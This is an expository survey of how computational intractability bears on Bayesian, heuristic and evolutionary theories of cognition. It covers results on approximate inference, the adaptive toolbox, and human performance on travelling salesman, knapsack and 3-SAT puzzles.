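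Defenders of sampling, including Adam Sanborn, Thomas Griffiths and Daniel Navarro, begin with processes that a brain could plausibly carry out, such as drawing samples or activating related memories. They rely on theorems showing that these processes would reach the exact Bayesian answer with unlimited time, and their case doesn't depend on a guarantee for every network. A brain with little time would make errors, and people's probability judgements do deviate systematically from Bayes' rule. Theorists have also shown that networks of spiking neurons can draw such samples in principle, although the constructions rely on biologically implausible assumptions.

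Variational methods, which are popular in neuroscience, replace the true distribution with the closest one from a simpler family. For example, they may treat all causes as independent or assume bell-shaped distributions. Their defenders value them because they reduce inference to gradually adjusting a few numbers, which neural circuits could plausibly do.

In the lamp example, the simplification loses the dependence between the two causes. After the observations, if the bulb works, there must be a power cut. The best independent approximation, by the usual measure of closeness, gives the power cut a probability of 100% and the burnt-out bulb 20%. The correct figures are 62.5% and 50%.

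Sampling and variational methods may well describe what brains do. But a theorem that sampling converges given unlimited time can't explain good performance within a second, and the simpler family of distributions used in a variational method is adequate only if the true distribution is close to it. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes?*, examines three interpretations of the claim that the mind approximates one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with each. He thinks these problems challenge one of the main reasons for adopting the Bayesian approach.

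### Restrictions that make inference tractable

In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, Kwisthout and van Rooij contrast the hardness results with the speed and ease of human inference. If the Bayesian models are right, the networks people use must have some property that makes inference easy.

The best-known candidate is low treewidth. Treewidth measures how closely a network resembles a tree. To calculate it, a theorist links any direct causes that share an effect, ignores the direction of the arrows, and then puts the variables into overlapping groups arranged in a tree. Each linked pair must appear together in some group, and the groups that contain a given variable must be connected in the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group minus one, for the arrangement that makes this group as small as possible.

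A program can work through groups of variables one by one and pass on only a summary of each. For yes-or-no variables, this takes roughly 2ᵗ⁺¹ steps per variable, where t is the treewidth. A chain has a treewidth of 1. A network with a thousand variables and a treewidth of 5 needs about 64,000 steps. In a square grid, such as an image in which each pixel depends on its neighbours, the treewidth equals the length of a side. At a billion steps per second, a 30-by-30 grid would take about half an hour, and a 100-by-100 grid is infeasible.

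Kwisthout describes low treewidth as also necessary for fast exact inference, but the proof relies on the exponential time hypothesis, which has since been refuted.

Low treewidth is enough for computing the probability of a single variable, and for finding the best explanation if the explanation covers every unobserved variable. Explanations often leave some variables out. Someone who wants to know why a friend is upset, for example, may not care about every event between the cause and the reaction. Finding the best explanation then requires a further restriction, such as a small number of possible causes or a best explanation that is highly probable. If the best explanation has probability p, the work for yes-or-no variables is multiplied by about 2^(log p / log(1 − p)). This factor is 2 when p is 50%, almost four million when p is 10%, and a 138-digit number when p is 1%.

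It is hard for a detailed explanation to have a high probability. If a person is 95% sure of each of ten independent facts, the best explanation that combines them has a probability of about 60%. With a hundred such facts, the probability is only about 0.6%.

All of these restrictions help exact methods, which leaves open whether approximation adds anything. Kwisthout (2015) notes that an explanation is easy to approximate where it is easy to compute exactly, but considers it unclear whether approximation also works under other conditions. For probabilities it does, because rejection sampling works in networks of any treewidth if the evidence isn't too improbable.

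Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, attribute the hardness of approximation to networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Their algorithm works if no variable's probability changes by too large a factor when its direct causes change. Huggins concludes that inference is tractable as long as the variables are "really random", since an almost deterministic network can encode a logic problem. But Kwisthout points out that the number of observations must also be small. Many weak clues can have the same effect as a deterministic rule. For example, thirty observations, each only twice as likely under one cause as under another, can together shift the odds by a factor of a billion.

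Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi, in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities*, prove that finding or approximating the best explanation remains NP-hard even when the network contains no extreme probabilities. A psychologist who wants to use one of these restrictions must therefore first decide whether people compute probabilities or explanations.

### Predictive processing

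According to predictive processing, a popular theory of the brain, each level of a hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below. The brain compares this prediction with the actual activity and uses the difference, the prediction error, to revise its hypotheses. When one eye is shown a house and the other a face, people see the two in alternation. On this theory, the images alternate because a blend of the two has a low prior probability, while either image alone leaves a prediction error that pushes the brain towards the other.

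In *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2012) quote the philosopher Andy Clark's claim that this architecture provides "a computationally tractable version of the so-called Bayesian Brain Hypothesis". The idea is appealing because a brain that processes only prediction errors seems to have little to do when its predictions are good.

Later proofs tested this claim for each step of the theory. Computing the prediction error is easy. Making the prediction is NP-hard, even if a level contains only one yes-or-no hypothesis and one yes-or-no prediction, because the variables that connect them can encode a logic problem. Revising a hypothesis to reduce the error is also NP-hard, even if the error is arbitrarily small. The same is true if the brain reduces the error by changing a single number in its model, making one more observation or taking one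 action.

The restrictions from the previous section apply here too. If a level makes eight yes-or-no predictions and has a treewidth of 5, prediction takes roughly 8,000 steps per variable. Clark could therefore be right that the brain performs tractable Bayesian inference, but the tractability would come from the structure of its models rather than from predictive processing. Nobody yet knows how to measure the treewidth of a model in a brain, so this remains a proposal for research.

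Defenders can reply that their neural models are tractable because they assume independent variables or bell-shaped distributions. This defence is good for perceptual tasks in which those assumptions hold, but much weaker for a theory of the whole mind, because Bayesian models of reasoning usually depend on the structured relations between causes that these assumptions remove.

### Behaving as if

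Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, two leading advocates of Bayesian models, question whether intractability matters. They work in the tradition of rational analysis, in which a researcher specifies a mental capacity's goals and environment, then derives the best possible behaviour. They argue that people can act as if they had done the calculations that show their behaviour to be rational without actually doing them, just as a bird can fly without knowing aerodynamics. Chater, Oaksford and two co-authors wrote in 2003 that once researchers understand rational models in this way, "these concerns about computational complexity disappear".

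Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish five things that "as if" could mean and reject each as a way around intractability.

| What "as if" could mean | Why the problem remains |
|---|---|
| The brain reaches the answer by a physical process other than computation | Nobody has found a physical system that solves NP-hard problems efficiently, despite claims about soap bubbles and proteins |
| The computation is unconscious or consists of many simple neural operations | A hardness proof covers every algorithm, whatever form it takes |
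| Evolution or learning did the work in advance | People understand endless new sentences and scenes, so the brain can't have stored an answer for each |
| People use rules of thumb | Their answers then differ from the model's on infinitely many inputs, so the model describes the wrong function |
| People come within a known distance of the rational answer | For many of these models, this is also intractable |

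They do accept a sixth meaning, based on van Rooij's remedy of restricting a model's inputs. People may behave as if they computed the intractable function on the inputs they normally meet, but not on every possible input, just as birds fly well in normal weather but not in every conceivable storm.

This preserves most of Chater and Oaksford's position, since a rational model can still explain why people's everyday behaviour is successful. But researchers still have to find the right restriction, and van Rooij and colleagues allow them to use an intractable model as a working hypothesis until they find the tractable one. The bird analogy works against the wider claim, because aerodynamics explains both why birds fly and when they can't.

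### The same question in economics

Economists also often assume that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, asks whether someone with limited computing power could do this. An investor, for example, may know how a firm's condition, accounts and auditing procedure produce its published report. To use the report, the investor still has to work out how likely it would be if the firm were healthy and how likely if the firm were in trouble.

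In Liu's model, the possible states, the actions and their payoffs are fixed, so any difficulty comes from interpreting the signal. Suppose that buying shares earns 4 if the firm is healthy and 1 if it is in trouble, while holding cash earns 2 either way. Buying is better if the probability that the firm is healthy exceeds one third. Liu proves that no fast method always makes the best choice unless one action is best in every state. The proof constructs a process whose signal puts this probability just above or just below the threshold, depending on whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a logical formula. The proof needs only two possible signals, and it relies on a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP because questions about majorities are at least as hard as those in NP.

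Approximation is again of limited help. An investor who ignores the report and always holds cash earns at least half of the best possible payoff in either state. If P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee even 51% of that payoff after every report. Choosing by a fair coin toss, which also ignores the report, raises the guarantee to 75% on average. Any higher guarantee is intractable under a similar assumption.

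A weaker requirement is to do well on average over all reports. If the two states are equally likely, always buying earns 2.5 on average, and an investor who knew the state would earn 3. Ignoring the report therefore secures at least 83% of the best possible average. Liu shows that guaranteeing a larger share for every reporting process is also intractable, under a stronger assumption on which some cryptography depends.

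Sampling can overcome this last obstacle if the number of possible reports is small. The investor simulates many reports for each state, counts how often each report occurs and chooses the action with the highest estimated payoff. If there are a hundred possible reports, about 75,000 simulations per state are enough, by Liu's formula, to achieve 95% of the best average payoff with 95% confidence. If each report consists of thirty yes-or-no details, the formula gives about 760 billion.

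Liu cites these results to justify sampling methods and theories of bounded rationality, in which people have limited capacity to think. But the results concern the worst case, and Liu stresses that particular reporting processes may be easy to interpret. The worst case deserves more attention here than in perception, because a firm with bad news can choose how to report it. Liu leaves open whether a firm could make its report harder to interpret without changing the information in it.

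## Heuristics, limited resources and evolution as ways out

Some researchers propose minds that are fast by design, rather than minds that approximate a demanding ideal. They reject the classical model of choice as intractable. In that model, a person picks the action with the highest expected utility (the value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) compares three such programmes, which differ on what makes the classical model slow. The adaptive toolbox drops optimisation, resource rationality takes into account the time and effort of thinking, and massive modularity drops the general-purpose reasoner.

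### Three designs for a fast mind

Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their research group hold that people make decisions using a collection of simple rules, or heuristics. The rules are "fast" because they need few steps and "frugal" because they ignore most of the available information. One of them is take-the-best, in which a person chooses between two options by going down a ranked list of cues. The example here is judging which of two invented cities has more inhabitants.

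| Cue, in order | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| National capital | no | no |
| Team in the top football league | yes | no |
| Main-line station | no | yes |
| University | no | yes |

Neither city is a capital, so the rule moves on to football, where the cities differ, and picks City A without using the last two cues. Someone who counted cues would choose City B, by two to one. Ignoring the later cues is safe if each cue outweighs all the later ones together, as letters do in a dictionary, where "azz" comes before "zaa". *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox* (Sweers, 2015) reviews simulations in which take-the-best predicted new cases at least as well as multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs every cue.

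A rule that fits its environment in this way is "ecologically rational". Gigerenzer's *Why Heuristics Work* (2008) describes the study of ecological rationality as finding out which environments a rule succeeds or fails in. The toolbox also needs a selector to pick the right rule for each situation, and the selector must itself be fast and frugal.

Resource rationality keeps optimisation but applies it to the use of a limited brain. If another hour of comparing phone contracts would save £5 and the hour is worth £15, it is rational to stop. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives the Rubik's cube as an example. A computer can solve any position in at most 20 moves using a gigantic look-up table. The fastest people take about 50 moves, but their method fits in a short booklet.

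Gigerenzer and two co-authors objected in 2011 that optimisation "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added". Finding the best compromise between thinking and acting can be harder than finding the best action. Falk Lieder and Griffiths replied in 2020 that people never have to solve this problem directly. They believe that for most decisions "the problem of finding a good decision mechanism has already been solved by ...".

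Defenders of massive modularity think the mind consists of many specialised modules, each of which deals with one kind of problem, such as detecting cheats in social exchanges, and can use only a small part of the available information. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2003 that tractability requires "a system of encapsulated modules", because an engineer would have to break the mind's work into separate problems. Jerry Fodor, who made modules famous, doubted that they could account for all of reasoning. *More Thumbs Than Rules* (2022) quotes an evolutionary argument for modularity, that natural selection builds special-purpose programs to solve recurring problems. It also describes the reply of Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who criticised biologists for splitting organisms into separate traits and inventing an adaptive story for each.

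### When a shortcut computes something else

Many researchers use heuristics more conservatively, keeping an intractable model of a capacity and adding that people compute it with a shortcut. In their 2012 article, van Rooij and colleagues argue that such an explanation contradicts itself.

The dinner host from the start of this subject shows why. Suppose Hal quarrels with Ann, Ben and Cleo, who also quarrel with Dan, Eve and Finn respectively. The host can avoid every quarrel by leaving out Ann, Ben and Cleo. A host who always removes the person with the most quarrels starts with Hal, then has to remove one person from each of the three remaining pairs, for a total of four. A psychologist who believes both the model and the shortcut has to predict three exclusions from the model and four from the shortcut. Data that confirm one prediction refute the other, and the shortcut can't explain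 how anybody arrives at three.

Van Rooij and colleagues answer five objections. A heuristic that gave the right answer in every test, as some defenders say theirs did, must still fail on other inputs, as greedy matching for analogies does. Others expect only a handful of failures, but if P ≠ NP, there must be infinitely many. If there were finitely many, a programmer could store the correct answers in a table and consult it first, which would give a fast exact method for an NP-hard problem. The heuristic could still be right on every guest list below a thousand names, so we can infer little from the proof about how often people should err.

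A defender can also say that the heuristic is right on all the inputs that matter. If the researcher specifies those inputs and justifies the choice, this is van Rooij's own remedy of restricting the model, and the "heuristic" computes the restricted model exactly.

The fourth objection is that a fast method's output may be close to the correct one. In Paul Thagard's theory of coherence, for example, people accept or reject each of their beliefs so as to satisfy as many constraints between them as possible. Suppose a fast method always came within three beliefs of the best answer. With 100 beliefs, only 166,751 answers are that close to the method's output, so a program could check them all and find the best. If no fast method can find the best answer, then none can guarantee to stay within a fixed number of beliefs of it. The proof doesn't cover errors that grow with the problem, such as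 getting 5% of the beliefs wrong, because the number of answers to check would then grow exponentially.

Finally, several heuristics might succeed together where each fails alone. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that, if they did, no fast procedure could pick out the correct answer from among theirs. In the dinner problem, however, picking is easy, because the host can run every heuristic and keep the shortest list. So for any finite set of fast heuristics, there is some party that all of them get wrong.

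Van Rooij and colleagues propose instead to revise the function and prove that the new one is tractable. This makes their argument less damaging to Gigerenzer than to Thagard, because Gigerenzer doesn't claim that simple rules maximise expected utility. Van Rooij and colleagues approve of replacing the best choice with one that is "good enough", but object that nobody had proved this version tractable.

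Logical formulas show how unreliable intuition is here. If each clause contains at most two propositions, a fast method can tell whether all the clauses can be true together, but making as many clauses true as possible is NP-hard. With longer clauses, making a chosen number of them true is also NP-hard in general. Making at least half of them true is always easy, because a program can assign truth values arbitrarily and, if fewer than half of the clauses are true, reverse every value.

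One of their examples of an intractable task, deciding with better odds than a coin toss whether a formula has a solution, needs a correction. Under standard assumptions, the task is intractable if a program must be correct at least 51% of the time on every formula. But a program can do very slightly better than a coin toss by testing a single random assignment.

### Where do the good rules come from?

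Take-the-best works only if the cues are in a suitable order. Four cues can be ordered in 24 ways, and ten in 3,628,800. Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon proved in 2006 that no polynomial-time method finds the best order unless P = NP. As Sweers reports, the same is true of finding an order guaranteed to be close to the best. Gigerenzer's version avoids the search by ranking the cues by how often each is right when it distinguishes two options. For 100 cities, this means checking 4,950 pairs, which is easy, though the resulting order may not be the best.

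Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018), in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, raised the same question about the whole toolbox. Toolbox theorists had accused classical theories of requiring demonic computing power. Otworowska and colleagues argue that the toolbox theory also requires such power, but in the process that fits the rules to the world, whether through evolution, development or learning.

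The formal problem, Toolbox Adaptation, starts from an environment, which lists the possible situations, the events present in each and the actions satisfactory there. A toolbox consists of a selector and a set of rules. Each rule is an ordered list of cues, each paired with an action, plus a default action. The selector is a similar list that leads to rules instead of actions. The task is to find a toolbox of limited size that chooses a satisfactory action in at least a given share of situations.

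In an invented example, an animal faces ten dangers and must stay put to feed when none is present. Its rule for fleeing can use only two signs, and it flees if it notices either one. None of the four signs below ever appears when the animal is safe.

| Sign | Dangers it accompanies |
|---|---|
| Smell | 1, 2, 6, 7 |
| Cry | 3, 4, 8, 9 |
| Shadow | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Tremor | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |

An animal that relies on smell and cry escapes eight dangers. Replacing either sign with shadow or tremor lowers the number to seven. The animal can reach the perfect rule, shadow and tremor, only by replacing both signs at once. An adaptive process that changes one sign at a time and accepts only improvements would therefore get stuck at eight.

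A process could try all six pairs of four signs, but with thousands of signs and longer rules the number of combinations becomes enormous, and no shortcut works in every case. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, simplify the 2018 proof that Toolbox Adaptation is NP-hard. They take the problem of choosing a small group of people in a network so that everyone else has a friend in the group, and translate it into Toolbox Adaptation. Each person becomes both a situation and a possible cue, and the cues of a successful rule form such a group.

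Rich and colleagues then tested assumptions that might have made the task easier. It stays NP-hard even if a good toolbox is certain to exist, if there are only two actions, or if the toolbox contains a single rule. It also stays NP-hard if the environment changes by only one event, situation or action at a time and the animal starts each time with a toolbox that suited the previous environment.

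This last result is possible because small changes can have large consequences. Suppose rustling at first accompanies all ten dangers, so fleeing from rustling is a perfect rule. Then a harmless species that also rustles moves in. This one new situation makes the cue unreliable, and the animal must find a combination of other signs that covers every danger, which is the original problem. Sweers used a similar construction in an earlier proof about perfect toolboxes.

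Sweers also looked for restrictions that make the problem tractable. Limiting the number of rules, their length or the required success rate is not enough, under an assumption similar to the one behind W[1]-hardness. The problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable if the environment has few events and either few actions overall or few satisfactory actions per situation. The number of events can be large if they fall into a few groups whose members always occur together, since one event from each group then carries all the information. Sweers considers this more plausible than a world with few events, because the front page of a newspaper contains more than a hundred yes-or-no facts. However, real cues usually occur together only some of the time, and Sweers leaves that case open.

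The method behind this positive result is to try every toolbox. In *How did Homo Heuristicus become ecologically rational?* (2015), Otworowska, Sweers and colleagues count about 2 × 10²⁷ toolboxes with twelve cues for a world of ten events and fifty actions. Trying them all at a billion per second would take 62 billion years, so a process that had to work this way would fail even in a very simple world.

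### Modules, resources and the classical mind

In their 2020 article, Rich and colleagues extend the argument to all three programmes. Their general problem is to find a mind, within a given class, whose actions reach a minimum average quality in a given environment. In the toolbox version, the mind has one way of choosing actions, which uses only a few features of each situation. A modular mind has several that work in parallel, each limited to a few features. There can be at most a third as many modules as situations, so that the mind cannot become a look-up table with a module for almost every situation. In the resource rationality version, the mind's use of resources must also stay below a limit.

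Finding a suitable mind is NP-hard in all three cases. Rich and colleagues conclude that the programmes make thinking easy only by leaving the difficult work to evolution. This fairly describes what Lieder and Griffiths wrote. Griffiths similarly compares evolution, which supplies the assumptions that let people learn from little data, to the "pre-training" of a machine-learning system.

The same article proves that a classical mind, which is intractable to run, is tractable to evolve. Evolution only has to supply one program of fixed length, which checks every possibility and selects the best. The comparison favours the classical mind, however, because the formal problem does not count the computation needed to run the program, and the agent is assumed to be able to judge how good each action is. A toolbox must have that knowledge built into its cues. Rich and colleagues acknowledge that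 a classical mind might have been impossible to evolve for other reasons.

### What evolution could have done

According to the 2019 article, finding a toolbox is NP-hard for every fixed success rate above zero, so it doesn't help that evolution doesn't have to find the best one. But very low success rates can be trivial to reach. If there are two actions and at least one is satisfactory in each situation, an animal that always performs the action that is satisfactory more often succeeds at least half the time. The article also states that the problem is hard when exactly one of two actions is satisfactory in each situation. This claim can therefore be true only for success rates above 50%.

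A rate of 1% can be hard to reach only if there are more than a hundred actions, or if in many situations nothing works. In such a world, 1% may be the most any toolbox could achieve, so the theorem does not settle whether evolution could quickly reach a decent fraction of what is possible. It could for rules like the one in the animal example, because a process that keeps adding the sign that covers the most remaining dangers always covers at least 63% as many dangers as the best rule with the same number of signs. The order of cues in take-the-best is a less favourable case, since even coming close to the best order is hard.

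Evolution also worked in particular environments, whereas the proofs cover every environment that could be described. The philosopher Richard Samuels makes this objection more generally, noting that almost any interesting problem takes more than polynomial time in the worst case. Rich and colleagues give the reply familiar from vision, that a theory with impossible cases needs to specify which cases it covers. They add that the conditions under which a rule succeeds differ from those under which a process can find it. Betting on the more famous tennis player works because more famous players tend to win, but this doesn't explain how anyone came to use the rule. That is easy to explain for a rule with a single cue, since a learner can try the cues one by one. The proofs concern large combinations of rules, while most of the evidence for the toolbox so far concerns individual rules.

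Rich and colleagues compare the suggestion that evolution produced good toolboxes of heuristics by luck to explaining a hundred tails in a row by saying that a fair coin happened to land that way. The luck would also have to be repeated, because environments keep changing. An evolutionary explanation has to describe a process that tends to produce good toolboxes.

The best reason to doubt that evolution was overwhelmed is the number of trials it had. Otworowska and colleagues estimate that a random toolbox in their simple world has a 1.9 in a billion probability of choosing correctly at least half the time. With a population of 500 and a new generation every 15 years, one such toolbox would appear after about 16 million years. With a population of a million, it would take only about 8,000 years. For a success rate of 70%, the population of a million would take almost six trillion years, while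 a trillion insects with a new generation every year would take about 385,000.

Parallel trials therefore help a great deal with small toolboxes but much less with large ones, as with parallel neurons in visual search. Even 10⁴⁰ trials could cover every combination of only about 133 yes-or-no features.

These estimates treat each animal as an independent random draw, although natural selection keeps partial successes and builds on them. Otworowska and colleagues included selection in simulations that began with 500 simple toolboxes. In the basic version, all 20 populations died out, often within a hundred generations, and the average toolbox chose correctly in 2.8% of situations. Other versions produced toolboxes that were good enough to survive but not ecologically rational. Simulations of such small, short-lived populations are weak evidence about species with millions of members and hundreds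 of thousands of generations.

Selection can't remove the worst-case difficulty, though. In 2020, Rich and colleagues pointed out that mutation, reproduction and selection form a randomised computation, so the limits expected of randomised algorithms apply to them. The same limits apply to cultural evolution. Whether evolution met the difficult cases depends on facts about real environments, such as how strongly cues are correlated and how often a partly successful rule leads by small steps to a better one. Nobody has measured these for a whole toolbox.

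Rich and colleagues suspect that evolution only partly explains people's strategies, and that it left people able to put together their own. An experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto (2006) provides some evidence for this, as it suggests that people learn from rewards which strategy to use. Learning a complete toolbox this way would be as hard as evolving one, since the proofs apply to any process of adaptation, but a person who faces a few familiar kinds of decision may never need a complete toolbox.

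## What people do when given hard problems

Since the 1990s, psychologists and economists have given volunteers NP-hard puzzles and compared their answers with the best possible ones. *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, a review of research on decision-making, calls it "basically an open empirical question" whether puzzles that are hard for computers are also hard for people, because nobody has a formal description of how the brain computes.

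### Drawing a short tour

Most of this research uses the travelling salesman problem. A volunteer sees dots, called "cities", and has to draw the shortest closed tour through all of them. The number of possible tours rises from 181,440 for ten cities to about 6 × 10¹⁶ for twenty, which a computer measuring a billion tours per second would need almost two years to check.

In 1996, James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod gave seven ten-city travelling salesperson puzzles to 45 people and seven twenty-city ones to 20 people, with at most five minutes for each. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) reports that people's tours were on average 3.8% longer than the shortest tour for ten cities and 6.3% longer for twenty. Always going to the nearest unvisited city gave tours that were on average 6.0% and 11.5% longer than the shortest.

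Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, asked 40 people to solve one puzzle of each size from 10 to 120 cities, with no time limit. The excess length of their tours levelled off at about 11% beyond 70 cities. Solution times rose almost linearly, from about 23 seconds for 10 cities to three and a half minutes for 120. Five other people traced finished tours to measure drawing time. With that subtracted, decision time grew by about one second per city.

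Dry and colleagues infer that people consider only a small part of the search space, which is surely right. But the linear rise in solution time doesn't measure how fast the puzzle's difficulty grows, because people choose when to stop. Their tours got worse as cities were added, at least up to 70 cities. A person who spends one second per city and accepts a longer tour will show a linear rise in time no matter how hard the problem is.

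The largest data set comes from *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which collected over 20 million tours from 1,107 people for 150,000 puzzles with 10 to 24 cities. The tours were again about 10% longer than the shortest possible, and people spent much more time thinking before their first move than before later ones.

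### Cities inside the outline

MacGregor and Ormerod found that a puzzle's difficulty depended on the number of cities inside the outline, not on the total number. The outline is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the cities. The shortest tour always visits the cities that touch the band in their order around it, and so did 449 of the 455 tours people drew. If every city touches the band, the band is the shortest tour.

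The number of cities inside the outline also matters in complexity theory. In 2006, Vladimir Deineko and three co-authors published an exact algorithm that takes about 2ᵏ × k² × n steps for n cities, k of them inside the outline. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable for k. In the 10-city puzzles that Dry and colleagues used, four cities were inside the outline, so the algorithm would take about 2,600 steps. But in their largest puzzles, at least 107 of the 120 cities were inside, and no brain or computer could carry out 2¹⁰⁷ steps. A small k can therefore explain how people might find the shortest tour in small puzzles, but not what they do in large ones.

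MacGregor and colleagues proposed that people follow the outline and make detours to nearby cities inside it. Their program's best tours differed in length from the best human ones by an average of 2.4% for 40 cities and 3.5% for 60. Yan and colleagues tested two simpler methods based on the outline and concluded that both produced tours that resembled a person's tour less than a randomly chosen tour by another person did. That conclusion depends on the measure of resemblance, because the outline methods scored poorly on measures that compare the order of visits but shared about 57% of their connections with a human tour, compared with 50% for two people's tours.

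The shortest tour shared 58% of its connections with a human tour, slightly more than human tours shared with each other. This suggests that many of people's departures from the shortest tour differ from person to person.

### A near-best tour is an easier goal

Yan and colleagues write that people often find good solutions to problems that are "computationally hard even for advanced computer algorithms". But in the travelling salesman problem, the hardness proof applies to finding the shortest tour, and a good tour is easier to find. In the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently proved that, for cities on a flat surface, a polynomial-time method can find a tour within any fixed percentage of the shortest. Human tours that are 10% too long are impressive, but they don't conflict with complexity theory. Inference in Bayesian networks is different, because even a rough approximation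 can be NP-hard.

Isaac and colleagues likewise treat success at a seemingly intractable task as evidence that people are solving a simpler one. Sarah Carruthers used a different argument to reach a similar conclusion in a 2015 thesis. She argued that people can't tell whether a tour is the shortest, so they can't know when they have reached the goal and must be working on "some other, unknown, task".

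In *Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours*, MacGregor (2017) looked for clues to what that task might be. Twenty people saw pairs of finished tours through the same cities, with lengths within about 1.5% of each other, and had ten seconds to pick the shorter. When one tour crossed itself, they judged it longer 66% of the time, although it was the shortest in nine of the ten sets. They also tended to choose the tour that enclosed a smaller area. People thus seem to judge length partly by visible signs that are easier to assess. They may also use crossings as a sign when drawing tours, since only 11 of the 455 tours from 1996 contained one.

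With feedback, people can also improve on their first attempt. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space* (2010), Acuña and Parada let 28 people try each of 28 traveling salesman puzzles as often as they liked and told them the length of every tour. When revising their best tour so far, participants were more likely to keep connections that belonged to the shortest tour than ones that didn't. After many attempts, their changes became more random. Acuña and Parada say people did well partly because few instances of an NP-hard problem are really hard. Their experiment doesn't test this, because their only measure of difficulty was the order in which they presented the puzzles.

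### Packing a knapsack

Experiments with the knapsack problem come closer to testing it. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight puzzles of 10 to 12 items each. Participants clicked items into and out of a knapsack while the screen showed the total weight and value. They had two attempts at each puzzle, of up to four minutes each, and earned more the closer they came to the highest possible value.

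People solving knapsack puzzles found the best selection in only 37.4% of attempts, but the average value of their selections was 97.4% of the maximum. Filling the knapsack at random would have achieved 85.3%. In puzzles where fewer people found the best selection, the average value tended to be closer to the maximum.

The success rate ranged from 3% to 74% across puzzles. An invented example shows how puzzles of the same size can differ. A hiker can carry 10 kilograms and chooses from four items.

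| Item | Weight (kg) | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Stove | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Sleeping bag | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Camera | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |

A greedy hiker goes down the list and packs whatever still fits. This hiker takes the tent and the camera, worth 16, but the stove and the sleeping bag are worth 18. If the hiker could carry one more kilogram, 11 in total, the greedy rule would pack the tent and the stove, worth 21, which is the best selection.

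Murawski and Bossaerts measured difficulty by the number of items that someone has to choose by trial and error before the greedy rule can correctly complete the solution. This number is zero with a limit of 11 kilograms and one with a limit of 10. With the lower limit, a hiker who tries each item as a first choice will eventually start with the stove, then follow the rule by leaving out the tent and adding the sleeping bag. In the experiment, people succeeded less often when this number was higher. They also tended to begin with items with a high value for their weight, as the greedy rule does. But the experiment used only eight puzzles, so many other properties of the puzzles could have produced the same pattern.

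### Why some instances are easy

Now suppose the hiker only has to say whether the knapsack can hold items worth at least a target value. The weight limit is still 10 kilograms, so the highest possible value is 18.

| Target | Answer | Selections that reach it | A quick way to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | 5 | The tent alone is enough |
| 18 | yes | 1 | None, and the greedy rule misses it |
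| 19 | no | 0 | None |
| 30 | no | 0 | At 2 per kg or less, 10 kg can't be worth more than 20 |

The puzzle is easy when the target is far below or far above the best possible value, and hard when it is close. Large logical formulas behave similarly. In a random 3-SAT formula with few clauses, almost any choice of truth values works, while a formula with many clauses soon leads to a contradiction. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) puts the transition between these cases at about 4.27 clauses per proposition, where half of random formulas have a solution. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) ran a standard solver on random formulas with 75 propositions and found that it needed the most decisions near this point.

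NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a researcher who picks small puzzles at random may get mostly easy ones. *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (2025) found that greedy rules did about as well as the language models of the time on random knapsack and travelling salesman puzzles, so it added a second set of puzzles that the greedy rules couldn't solve optimally.

### Do people struggle with the same instances?

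In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) tested whether people also struggle near these thresholds. Each participant answered yes-or-no questions about one of three problems. The logic puzzles were shown as light bulbs with switches, and participants had to decide whether all the bulbs could be on at once.

| Problem | Puzzles | Size | Time limit | Correct answers | Variation in accuracy explained by distance from the threshold |
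|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman | 72 | 20 cities | 40 seconds | 85% | 74% |
| 3-SAT | 64 | 5 propositions | 110 seconds | 87% | 17% |
| Knapsack | 72 | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% | 47% |

The last column uses a measure called instance complexity. For knapsacks, it is the gap between the target and the best possible value, divided by the total value of the items. In the hiker's puzzle, it is 8/34 for a target of 10 and 1/34 for a target of 19. The measure did worst for 3-SAT, where it is zero for every formula that has a solution and so can't distinguish between those formulas.

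People were less accurate near the threshold in all three problems. Their odds of a correct answer were about eight times lower for travelling salesman puzzles, five times lower for 3-SAT and four times lower for knapsacks. People also spent longer on puzzles near the threshold in the two tasks that let them set their own pace. However, they took longest on 3-SAT puzzles with too many clauses to have a solution, probably because there was more to read.

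The experiment also suggests how people search. Among puzzles with no solution, people did better when the target was further out of reach. If they had tried candidates one by one, all these puzzles would have been equally hard. Franco and colleagues conclude that people rule out many candidates at once, as the hiker does by multiplying 10 kilograms by 2.

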